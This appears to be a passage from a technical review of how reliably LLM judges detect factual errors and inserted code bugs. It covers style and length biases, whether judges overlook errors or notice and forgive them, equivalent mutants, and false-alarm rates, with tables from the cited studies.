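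*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to combine the two sides. The question alone determines the right answer in some tasks, while in others the answer also depends on further context, which then acts like a certificate for an NP problem. For example, a patient's record could make it easy to check a drug dose that would otherwise be impossible to check. If the right answer remains uncertain even with all the context, no checker with fixed rules can always be right. The comparison with P and NP is only an analogy, because a question can determine its answer and still be extremely hard to solve.

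A judge that can solve a problem may not use that ability when judging answers to it. Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such a judge can still accept a wrong answer unless it first commits to its own. But Gozel (2026) reports in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* that a judge that commits first uses its own answer as the standard, so when that answer is wrong, it accepts answers with the same mistakes and rejects correct ones. In one of Gozel's coding tasks, a smaller model judged more accurately than a stronger one because it was better at that task.

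Another finding complicates the idea that judges miss errors because they can't solve the problem. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), judges rejected more correct answers as the problems became harder, but how often they caught wrong answers showed no clear trend. One possible reason is that a judge that gets the problem wrong will usually disagree with whatever answer it sees, so it rejects correct answers and catches wrong ones by luck.

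### The test gives a misleading figure

A high miss rate may also come from faulty test items. Ballı had language models write wrong answers in Turkish, but a software setting cut one model's answers off after a few words. One judge then seemed to do 32 percentage points worse in Turkish than in English. The result held up in a larger sample and a controlled experiment, but disappeared when Ballı corrected the setting.

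A little algebra shows how much such items can distort a miss rate. Suppose that a share $q$ of the supposed errors do no harm. Let $m$ be the judge's miss rate on the real errors and $f$ the rate at which it flags the harmless ones. Then

$$\text{measured miss rate}=(1-q)\,m+q\,(1-f).$$

In Farrow and colleagues' clinical reviews, the share of doubtful errors was roughly $q=0.2$. With that value and invented values of $m=0.3$ and $f=0.1$, the judge misses 30% of the real errors, but the measured miss rate is 42%.

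By the formula, a judge that caught every real error would have a measured miss rate of at most $q$. Harmless errors could therefore fully explain GPT-4-Turbo's 48% miss rate in FBI only if they made up nearly half of the injected errors, which is hard to believe because students had screened the errors. This explanation is much more plausible for the deleted steps in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, where one could argue that most of the altered solutions were still acceptable.

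Other flaws in the test can make judges look better than they are. An injected error may be so blatant that almost any judge would catch it. It may also clash with the surrounding text, whereas a model that makes a mistake unprompted will often carry it through the rest of the answer. A program that swaps names or numbers makes errors that are easy to verify, but Ballı concedes that they may look unnatural and cover only the kinds the programmer thought of. So someone can criticize the test without believing that judges are better than their miss rates indicate.

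Critics also object to counting only misses. For teams that run judges in production, false alarms can be the larger problem, as they were at MagicSchool. Test sets made up mostly of injected errors hide false alarms. Asgari and colleagues point out that if 90% of the answers are faulty, even a rubric that fails almost everything will look accurate. Stricter rules can also cause more false alarms. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) collected three verdicts on each mathematics solution. Requiring all three to approve, instead of just one, raised two judges' rejection rates on unedited solutions by 7 and 18 percentage points.

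### What each view predicts

Some of these predictions come from the researchers who hold the views, and others follow from their reasoning.

| Explanation | Rubrics | Reference answers | Stronger judges | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges are unreliable | Uneven gains; many misses remain | Some help, but misses remain | Still need checking by people | Missed at least as often, since injected errors are meant to be clear |
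| Instructions are vague | Large gains if the rubric names the fault; needless criteria cause false alarms | Help mainly by showing what a good answer includes | Little change with the same rubric | Caught if the rubric covers them |
| Knowledge or evidence is missing | Little help unless they supply the missing facts | Large gains where the judge could not find the answer itself | Gains where they know or can work out more; none where the evidence is absent | Missed more often, especially if the judge has the same gap in its knowledge |
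| The test misleads | Fewer misses, but more false alarms | Gains look too large if the faulty copy came from the reference | Should still pass "errors" that do no harm | A different miss rate, which could be higher or lower |

The explanations are mostly compatible. One judge might let a spelling mistake pass because its instructions don't mention spelling, miss a wrong date because it lacks the knowledge to detect it, and correctly accept a "faulty" answer whose error does no harm. All three count as misses. Doddapaneni and colleagues' advice to be cautious applies to the first two.

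Asgari and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both found that changing the judge mattered less than changing another factor, but that factor differed between the studies. Asgari and colleagues always gave their judges a full inventory of the cloud system, so the judges never lacked evidence in that task. Kumar and colleagues kept the instructions the same in their main comparison. Neither study's result shows that the factor it held constant is unimportant. When Kumar and colleagues varied several inputs in a further experiment, the source text accounted for the whole gain in errors found, while stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most.

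The explanations conflict over particular misses. Suppose an experimenter reverses a fact in an answer and the judge passes the answer. If the judge gets that fact right when asked about it directly, it had the knowledge, and better instructions might have been enough. If it gets the fact wrong, using a rubric to instruct it to check the facts won't help, but giving it a source text might.

These explanations also imply different results for natural errors. Injected errors come from questions that some model answered correctly, while natural errors come from questions that at least one model got wrong. If misses come from gaps in knowledge, judges should do worse on natural errors, particularly those made by models similar to the judge. Lu and colleagues did find that judges were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. If vague instructions are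 the main cause, the source of an error should matter much less, as long as the rubric covers that error.

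## Whether judges overlook factual errors or notice them and forgive them

A judge that scores a faulty answer as high as the clean version may have failed to detect the error, or may have detected it and given it little weight. Suppose an answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day. One judge calls the advice sound and gives the answer 8 out of 10. Another writes that ten cups is far too many but that the answer is otherwise clear and thorough, and also gives it 8. If the clean answer also got an 8, a study that compares only scores will record that both judges missed the error.

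The judge that overlooked the coffee error needs help finding errors, such as a source text, a second version to compare or a more knowledgeable model. These won't help the judge that noticed the error and forgave it, which needs a different scoring rule, such as one that limits the score of any answer containing a false claim. A team that looked only at the scores might pay for a stronger judge that explains its score better but still gives the answer an 8.

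Let $n$ be the share of errors a judge notices and $p$ the share of those that it penalises. If it lowers scores only for errors it has noticed, then

$$\text{miss rate}=(1-n)+n(1-p).$$

A judge's miss rate includes both the errors it overlooks and the errors it notices but forgives. A miss rate of 50% could come from a judge that notices half the errors and penalises all of those, or from one that notices every error and penalises half. To tell these apart, researchers have to read what the judge wrote or ask it about the error directly.

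### Long answers with errors and short answers without

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared factual errors with other faults. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions that needed no expertise. The answers were of six types, each written at about 100 words and again at about 50. One type was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors, and one had about three major errors. Minor errors were mostly made-up names or wrong numbers, while major ones included bad advice, such as the ten cups of coffee. The other two types had correct content but were written in the style of an advanced learner of English who makes spelling mistakes or an intermediate learner who makes grammatical ones. Wu and Aji checked all the answers by hand and edited those that did not follow the instructions.

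GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 then compared every pair of answers to the same question in both orders, 5,280 comparisons in all. So did 377 crowd workers, who shared the work between them, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. An answer type gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses, starting from about 1,000. If types A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A against B, counting a tie as half a win, is

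$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

The last column of the table gives GPT-4's ratings when it judged accuracy alone.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | Claude-1 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1320 | 1482 | 1200 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1265 | 1415 | 1120 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1182 | 1206 | 993 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 979 | 861 | 794 |
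| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1126 | 1213 | 1139 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 904 | 771 | 1018 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1052 | 1096 | 1158 |

GPT-4 clearly noticed factual errors, since its ratings fell as the errors became more numerous and more serious. The rating gaps imply that a correct answer has an expected score of about 97% against one with major errors, but only about 60% against one with a single minor error. The crowd workers barely distinguished between any of the types of answer.

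GPT-4 also gave other qualities more weight than accuracy. It rated answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and answers with several major errors above correct ones in poor English. The experts reversed the second ranking by a wide margin, rating the answers with major errors 892 and the correct ones in poor English 1108.

These ratings can't show whether GPT-4 had noticed the errors in the answers it preferred, so Wu and Aji read its explanations. They found that GPT-4 sometimes missed the errors and sometimes detected them but still preferred an answer with several major errors to a short correct one. They did not report how often each happened. The prompt had also asked GPT-4 to consider the level of detail, so its preference for longer answers came partly from following instructions.

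The test is less controlled than one with injected errors, because GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch instead of editing a clean answer. For example, the correct answer about stress recommends exercise, sleep and a support network, while the one with minor errors recommends tennis, yoga and running a marathon. A judge could reasonably prefer one to the other for reasons unrelated to the errors.

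### Scoring accuracy separately

Wu and Aji proposed asking judges for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. When GPT-4 judged only accuracy, short correct answers moved above those with several minor errors, and answers with grammatical mistakes moved above those with major factual errors. This suggests that GPT-4 could detect many of the errors that had not decided its overall verdicts. But asking about accuracy may also make a judge look harder for errors, raising $n$ as well as $p$, so the result isn't proof.

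The verdicts had to come from separate prompts. When GPT-4 judged all three qualities in one prompt, answers with one minor error got a higher accuracy rating than short correct answers, 1221 to 1146. With separate prompts, the short correct answers got the higher rating, 1158 to 1120. Wu and Aji suspect that the qualities influence one another when a model judges them together, even if it is told to treat them independently.

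Separate verdicts also leave open how much accuracy should count. GPT-4 still rated answers with several minor errors much more helpful than short correct ones (1248 to 1009), and rated the language of the two about equally. A plain average of the accuracy, helpfulness and language ratings would again put the answers with errors ahead, at 1147 to 1122. A developer who wants factual errors to matter has to give accuracy more weight or set a minimum for it.

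### One wrong fact and a sarcastic tone

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's answers and measured how far its score fell. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. The judge in this test was GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. Its instructions listed correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, but did not specify how to weigh them.

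To make the wrong answers, the researchers reviewed each response and changed one important fact, for example by replacing "always" with "never". They had GPT-4o-mini write the other versions, telling it to make the answers repetitive, as short as possible, or sarcastic and irritating without changing the factual claims.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
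| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges have a hidden bias towards style and are lenient on major factual errors. Their result is striking, particularly since the shorter answers lost most of their score even though conciseness was a listed criterion. But the 13% could also reflect errors that the judge overlooked. Sarcasm runs through every sentence, so any judge will notice it, whereas a single changed fact is easy to miss. The test doesn't show how many of the wrong facts GPT-4o-mini noticed, so it can't show how lightly the model treated them.

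The factual errors and the sarcasm also did unequal amounts of damage. A long answer with one false statement may still be mostly useful and can still beat the older model's answer. An answer that is sarcastic throughout would be more comparable to one with every fact wrong. The study still shows that a model can lose far more on this kind of leaderboard for an unpleasant manner than for one serious mistake per answer.

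Feuer and colleagues also asked four judge models for an overall preference and a separate preference on each of the five criteria. Across the models they tested, the style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. A judge that put style first would produce this pattern, but so would one that formed an overall impression and then gave a style score to match.

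### What judges write about the errors

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, tested directly whether judges notice factual errors. They took 106 Korean answers that people had scored above 4 out of 5 and dropped 18 whose instructions did not suit the test, such as requests for imaginary stories. A person then added false information to the rest by changing a word, a sentence or a paragraph. Three reviewers checked the marked passages, and the researchers kept only the 54 answers that all three agreed were false.

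Nobody could say how many points to deduct for each error, so the researchers ignored the scores and read the judges' feedback. When scoring single answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each identified only 9 of the 54 errors.

| Size of the change | Answers | GPT-4o identified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |

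Judges may notice more errors than they write down, but they reported only one in 68 attempts at the word-level changes, which is hard to explain as forgiveness. The reviewers had an easier job because someone had marked the suspect passages for them.

When the same judges saw the faulty answer beside the original, GPT-4o identified 26 of the errors and Claude 32. GPT-4o had not mentioned at least 17 of its 26 when it saw the faulty answer alone, and Claude had not mentioned at least 23 of its 32. Failure to locate the error probably explains at least some of these misses, because the comparison supplied no new source of facts. Some of the gain must be luck, though, since a judge that spots the one difference between two answers can guess which version is false and be right half the time.

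The judges' verdicts also seem more accurate than their explanations. GPT-4o chose the original in 36 of the 54 pairs, so in at least 10 of those it picked the right answer without identifying the error. Son and colleagues also found that the two judges invented false reasons for preferring one answer in 13 and 16 cases. Two reward models, which return a number with no explanation, chose the original in only 23 and 21 pairs.

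In FBI, Doddapaneni and colleagues checked explanations on a larger scale. They took the cases in which GPT-4-Turbo had not lowered its score and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo whether the explanation mentioned any mistake. With the plain prompt, it found such a mention in 140 of 904 cases (15%). The share was 38% for reasoning errors and 8% for factual ones. Counting these mentions as catches would reduce the overall miss rate from 48% to 41%, so the explanations did not mention most of the missed errors.

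The counts for factual errors under the four prompts that asked for an explanation show something the averages hide:

| Prompt | Score lowered | Mistake mentioned, score unchanged | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 220 | 21 | 239 |
| Rubric | 131 | 31 | 321 |
| Named quality | 127 | 111 | 245 |
| Named quality and rubric | 114 | 78 | 291 |

(The plain prompt's row adds up to 480 of the 483 factual errors, because the published counts leave out three cases.)

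GPT-4-Turbo's explanations suggest that it noticed about as many errors with the named-quality prompt, which asked about made-up content, as with the plain one (238 and 241). But it lowered its score for only 127 of the errors it noticed with the named-quality prompt, compared with 220 for the plain one. Naming the quality therefore seems mostly to have made the judge less likely to deduct points for errors it noticed, although the scores alone would suggest that it became much worse at finding them. A coarser scale could have this effect, but the paper gives a three-point scale only for the prompts with rubrics.

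These figures are rough. GPT-3.5-Turbo was weak at reading comprehension even in 2024, and its task was to find any reported mistake, so it could have counted complaints about something other than the injected error. The table also counts every lowered score as evidence that the judge noticed the error, but GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score for many harmless edits.

An explanation may also be a poor record of why the judge gave its score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves using a judge's feedback, warns that when a form asks for the score first, the model chooses a number and then writes reasons to justify it. If so, the absence of an error from such an explanation is weak evidence that the judge could not detect it. The evidence is somewhat stronger when the form asks for the explanation first.

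### Errors and biases

Researchers have often described every wrong verdict as a bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, object to this. They call it a judgment error when a judge misjudges an answer's quality because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. A bias, in their terms, is a systematic change in verdicts caused by something irrelevant to the task, such as length or a confident tone. They write a judge's verdict as

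$$J=f(Q,Z,C),$$

where $Q$ stands for the answers' relevant qualities, $Z$ for their irrelevant features and $C$ for the surrounding context. A biased judge changes its verdict when $Z$ or $C$ changes and $Q$ does not. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error about $Q$, and Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for listing such cases as biases.

Overlooking a false fact is a judgment error in this sense. Forgiving one is harder to classify. If the judge notices the false fact but an impressive citation sways its verdict anyway, that is a bias. If it notices the false fact but treats it as minor in an otherwise useful answer, it has neither misread the answer nor responded to anything irrelevant. Any fault then lies in $f$, the way the judge weighs relevant qualities against each other. The developer may want different weights, but has to specify them.

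Zhou and colleagues first gave each judge ordinary pairs of answers and kept only the pairs it judged correctly, so that errors it already made would not count as bias. They then added a distraction, usually one that favoured the worse answer, and counted how many verdicts became wrong. The rate was 35% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest of the 11 judges that write out their verdicts.

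Even the 10% probably overstates the bias, because some verdicts would have changed anyway. Claude switched from right to wrong 384 times but from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed a strong bias. It switched from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%.

When the worse answer was longer, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, reversed 30% of its correct verdicts, so the preference for length that Wu and Aji found in GPT-4 had not disappeared from later judges. An emotional tone overturned only 8% of o4-mini's verdicts and 5.5% of Claude's. This effect is smaller than Feuer and colleagues' result for sarcasm might suggest, but the test mostly used ordinary cheerfulness or regret, and no answers were rewritten to be irritating.

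### Later tests of factual errors

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 2,092 pairs of short answers. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with one fault: a made-up fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. The judges had to choose the better answer, so guessing would give 50%. Most of them scored above 90% on most measures. These pairs were easy for most of the judges, but the results show little about whether the judges would notice the same errors in a single answer.

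Results were much more uneven on 139 harder pairs, which the researchers built without selecting for cases that the judges got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 81% of the cases with made-up facts, GPT-4o in 42% and GPT-4o-mini in 27%. These figures rest on only 39 pairs, but the interval for GPT-4o-mini, 15% to 38%, is well below the 50% or so expected by chance from a judge that overlooked the false facts. GPT-4o-mini seems to have favored something in the faulty answers, perhaps the extra detail.

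Missing qualifications were harder for the stronger judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly only 37% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, third from last overall, did best with 57%. The test had only 30 such pairs, so this ranking may change with more pairs, but FBI also found that GPT-4-Turbo had more trouble with deleted facts than with most other changes to facts.

Li and colleagues also checked whether judges gave relevant reasons for correct verdicts, using 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. By another model's assessment, 86% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations identified the relevant error or difference, compared with 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The intervals are too wide to rank the judges (Gemini's runs from 11% to 78%), but the results fit Son and colleagues' finding that judges can choose the right answer without identifying what is wrong with the other.

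*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gives a clearer example. Its judges had to catch answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. When shown both the old and new versions, qwen2.5:14b caught 62% of the faults and Gemma caught 76%, counting any complaint. The figures fell to 33% and 24% when a complaint counted only if it objected to the right clause for being out of date. Almost all the complaints about faulty answers named the correct clause, so the drop came mostly from judges giving the wrong reason. The judges also flagged many correct answers. The stricter figures are uncertain because the program that applied the stricter rule agreed with a human reader on only 35 of 50 test replies.

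So a judge can be credited with catching an error it never understood, and the formula for $n$ and $p$ doesn't account for this. If a study counts any drop in score as a catch, it will count some overlooked errors as caught. Checking the judge's stated reason removes many of these accidental catches, but it also penalises judges that noticed an error and explained it badly.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges' marks with experts' marks on students' mathematics, also provides evidence of forgiveness. In two of its case studies, the judge named the student's main error and still gave too many marks. The paper attributes this less to missed errors than to a more lenient marking policy than the experts'. The students made these errors themselves, so the failure also occurs outside edited answers. But a few case studies can't show how common it is, and the judge gave some of the extra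 marks for a plausible method or a correct final answer.

A judge may even mistake a fault for a strength. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. The paper calls this "misvaluation" and argues that telling a judge to pay more attention will not fix it. The judge had looked at the relevant code and drawn the wrong conclusion, so it needed to be told what counts as bad error handling.

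One way to keep a judge from forgiving errors is to calculate the final score with a formula instead of letting the judge choose it. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested RAGAS, a tool that uses a language model to split an answer and a correct reference into separate claims and check them against each other. A formula then turns the results into a score. The researchers made four increasingly false versions of each correct answer, so that a date might change first, then a year, then the name of a country. RAGAS's scores tracked the increasing errors better than those of judges that scored answers directly.

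With this method, a claim marked false always lowers the score, however well written the rest of the answer is. The model can still overlook a false claim, and the formula counts a wrong date and dangerous advice equally unless someone adds weights. The method also needs a correct answer to compare against, which makes errors easier to notice, so its advantage over direct scoring can't be credited to the formula alone.

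## Whether judges catch bugs inserted into working code

Code suits injected errors because a computer can check whether a change broke the program. When an experimenter alters a medical answer, people have to agree that the change made it worse, and Farrow and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed. With a program, the experimenter runs the original and the altered copy on the same tests, and if only the original passes, the change broke the program. A judge also has less discretion to excuse an error in code, because a single bug makes "no" the right answer to "does this program meet its requirements?"

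In several of the studies below, judges caught about nine in ten inserted bugs or more. But they also rejected many programs that worked.

Running a program shows whether it works only if the tests are good. Crupi and colleagues, whose study is discussed below, checked a benchmark of 460 programming problems before using it. For 59 problems, the benchmark's own solution failed the tests. For another 27, the tests passed a function that was empty or only returned a fixed value. The researchers dropped all 86. Even sound tests can be too few to expose a subtle fault. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) had language models write mutants that passed a problem's basic tests, and counted a mutant as a verified fault only if it then failed a larger, hidden set. An experimenter with only the basic tests would have labelled all of these faulty programs as working.

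### Equivalent mutants

Equivalent mutants, edited copies that behave just like the original, can be hard to recognise. Suppose a loop counts up from 0 in steps of one and continues while `i < n`. Changing the condition to `i != n` looks like a bug, but if `n` is never negative, both loops stop at the same point.

No method can find all equivalent mutants. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* that the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can tell for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. For example, an edit after a loop has an effect only if the loop ends, and no algorithm can determine that for every loop.

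Estimates of how common these mutants are differ widely. Shu and colleagues cite a range of 4% to 39% in real projects, while *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats the share as usually negligible. If the share were 39%, even a perfect judge would appear to miss more than a third of the bugs.

The usual way to exclude equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code, is to keep only mutants that fail a test the original passes. But this filter also discards real bugs that the tests miss, and those are probably the subtle ones that would be hardest for a judge to catch.

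A few bad labels can make judges seem to miss many more bugs than they do. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of code that describes computer hardware. At first, most of them seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source. An audit traced all of these apparent misses to three flawed items containing delay statements. On the remaining items, nine of the 12 models missed no bugs.

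### A variable that is too small

Suppose a C++ program adds up a list of numbers and keeps the total in a 64-bit `long long` variable. Someone changes the variable's type to `int`, which usually has 32 bits. The program still compiles, and given 5, 7 and 9, it still prints 21.

A signed 32-bit variable can hold nothing larger than $2^{31}-1$, or 2,147,483,647. If the list contains three values of one billion, the total no longer fits. In practice the stored value usually wraps round, losing $2^{32}$:

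$$3{,}000{,}000{,}000-4{,}294{,}967{,}296=-1{,}294{,}967{,}296.$$

Whether the edit is a bug depends on the inputs that the problem allows. If a list has at most $n$ numbers, each between 0 and $M$, the smaller variable is safe whenever

$$nM\le 2^{31}-1.$$

The edit does no harm if the input has at most 100 numbers no larger than 1,000, because the total never exceeds 100,000. But if the limits are 100,000 numbers and a billion, the total can reach $10^{14}$, which makes the program fail. Since the code is the same in both cases, a judge can't tell whether the edit introduced a bug unless it sees the limits on the input. Tests will also miss the fault unless at least one uses large numbers.

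### Paid reviewers and model critics in 2024

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an early OpenAI study, compared models with professional reviewers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. It did not enforce this requirement strictly, but the researchers noticed that the requirement made the bugs subtler.

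Other contractors then reviewed the code without knowing where the bugs were. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. ChatGPT reviewed the same code, as did CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained mostly on inserted bugs. Without knowing who had written each review, contractors rated whether it described the known bug, so a vague complaint could not easily count as catching it.

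Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the paid reviewers, and contractors preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people wrote shorter reviews. They also cite gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs. They still expect that some people could beat the models.

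The models also made many more false complaints than people did, including both invented bugs and nitpicks. CriticGPT made fewer false complaints than ChatGPT, and contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer than CriticGPT alone, but McAleese and colleagues still called the models' rate "quite high". Reviews that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false complaints. The main version of CriticGPT used a search that made it quote passages and comment on them, about four times per review, so it never passed code without complaint.

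In another experiment, CriticGPT helped contractors find overlooked faults in ChatGPT answers, though most of the problems it reported did not substantially lower an answer's rating. It reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, contractors checked the answer again, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critic's help, a second contractor rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

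CriticGPT's predecessors were less useful on hard competition problems. Contractors saw two programs, one correct and one not, and had 20 minutes to choose without running them. Comments from an early critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. OpenAI nevertheless announced in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to add such critics to the process in which people rate ChatGPT's answers.

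### 332 functions, their mutants and their harmless rewrites

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, used mutants to check whether judges understood the code they approved. They first had eight models judge Java and Python functions, most of which the same models had written, and compared their verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it approved 50% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python it approved 35% of the faulty functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones.

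The researchers then took 332 correct functions, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had approved. They used a tool to make a mutant of each function, and they also rewrote each original by hand without changing its behaviour, for example by turning one kind of loop into another or renaming a variable. A judge that understood the original should reject the mutant and approve the rewrite.

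| Judge | Language | Mutants rejected | Harmless rewrites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java | at least 88% | 21% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python | 97% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Java | at least 88% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Python | at least 88% | 54% |

The original functions can't be used to measure a false alarm rate, because the researchers chose only functions that the judges had approved. Subtracting the rejection rate for harmless rewrites gives a fairer comparison, in which GPT-4-turbo's lead is 61 percentage points in Python and at least 67 in Java. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected harmless rewrites of more than half of the Python functions it had just approved, so its high catch rate is largely due to a tendency to reject code whether or not it has a bug.

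Crupi and colleagues' description of this test does not mention running the mutants to exclude equivalent ones. But there can't have been many in the Python set. Suppose a share $q$ of the mutants were equivalent and GPT-4-turbo rejected 36% of those, as it did with the rewrites. Even if it caught every real bug, it would have rejected a share $1-0.64q$ of the mutants. For that share to reach 97%, $q$ can be at most about 5%.

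GPT-4-turbo did far better on the mutants than on the faulty functions that models had written, partly because the mutants came from functions it had already judged correctly. The researchers read 15 wrong approvals of model-written functions from each of the eight judges. In 37% of them, the judge failed to notice the wrong behaviour, such as the lack of a check that the description had asked for. Missing or unclear information accounted for more of the wrong approvals. In 32%, the judge didn't know about something the function needed from the surrounding code, and in 27% the description was ambiguous.

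Missing context may have mattered less than it appears from that breakdown. When Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only functions that did not depend on outside code, the judges did no better overall. The most common reason for wrong rejections, at 33%, was that the judge criticised statements that were not in the function or reported that a requirement was missing when the code met it.

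### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how often judges accepted buggy code and rejected correct code. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five judges read the programs without running them. With the simplest prompt, they answered only yes or no to whether the code was correct. With the longest, they also had to explain any "no" and correct the code.

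These are the results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with paired discrimination worked out from the published rates:

| Judge | Prompt | Bugs missed | Correct programs rejected | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes or no | 2% | 26% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | Explain and fix | 0% | 73% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes or no | 2% | 26% | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Explain and fix | 1% | 36% | 0.63 |
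| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes or no | 9% | 26% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Explain and fix | 5% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Yes or no | 7% | 36% | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Explain and fix | 5% | 49% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes or no | 17% | 57% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explain and fix | 6% | 84% | 0.10 |

The longer prompt reduced every judge's miss rate and made every judge worse at telling buggy programs from correct ones. GPT-4o suffered most.

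The longer prompt's request to explain and repair faults seems to make a "no" verdict more likely, perhaps because it implies that there are faults to find. The extra rejections probably don't come from more careful reasoning, since the judge has to give its verdict before writing any explanation.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that judges gave for rejecting correct programs. Almost half claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which it would fail, and 14% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. As a remedy, they propose running the original program and the judge's corrected version on the same tests, plus new ones based on the task description, and giving the judge's complaint little weight if the original passes.

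On QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms with known defects, Mistral Small with the simplest prompt missed 40% of the bugs even though it also rejected 40% of the correct programs. Its paired discrimination was only 0.20.

Models reviewing hardware designs showed the same imbalance in late 2026. The 12 models in *RTLReviewBench* missed the inserted bug in 9 of 504 mutants (just under 2%) but rejected about a fifth of the correct designs. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that models had introduced into the same designs without being asked to, so the mutants were easier to catch. False alarms were more common than missed bugs in both cases. Reviewing real projects is harder still. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best agent caught 64% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the code.

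### Four judges and 555 altered contest programs

Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, tested judges on programs from a contest in which participants could use AI. The judges could not have seen the problems in training, because the organisers released them only when the contest began. The researchers copied 134 C, C++ and Java programs that had passed the contest's tests, and inserted one fault into each copy using one of four simple edits.

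| Fault | Copies | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller variable | 97 | `long long` becomes `int` |
| Wrong boundary | 91 | `<=` becomes `<`, or the reverse |
| Loop ends early | 71 | `i < n` becomes `i < n - 1` |
| Wrong operation | 89 | `a + b` becomes `a - b` |

The researchers also made 207 copies with harmless edits, bringing the total to 555 altered programs. In 134 of these copies they added a comment, and in the other 73 they changed `i++` to `++i` at the top of a loop, where the two do the same thing.

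Each judge saw the problem statement and one program, and estimated the probability that the contest would accept it. The main analysis covers only cases in which the judge had given the unaltered program at least 0.5. This is reasonable, since a judge that already thinks a program is broken can't lower its estimate much in response to a new bug, but it leaves out many false alarms. GPT-5.2 gave less than 0.5 to 75 of the 134 accepted programs, or 56%. The other three judges did so for 12% to 37% of them.

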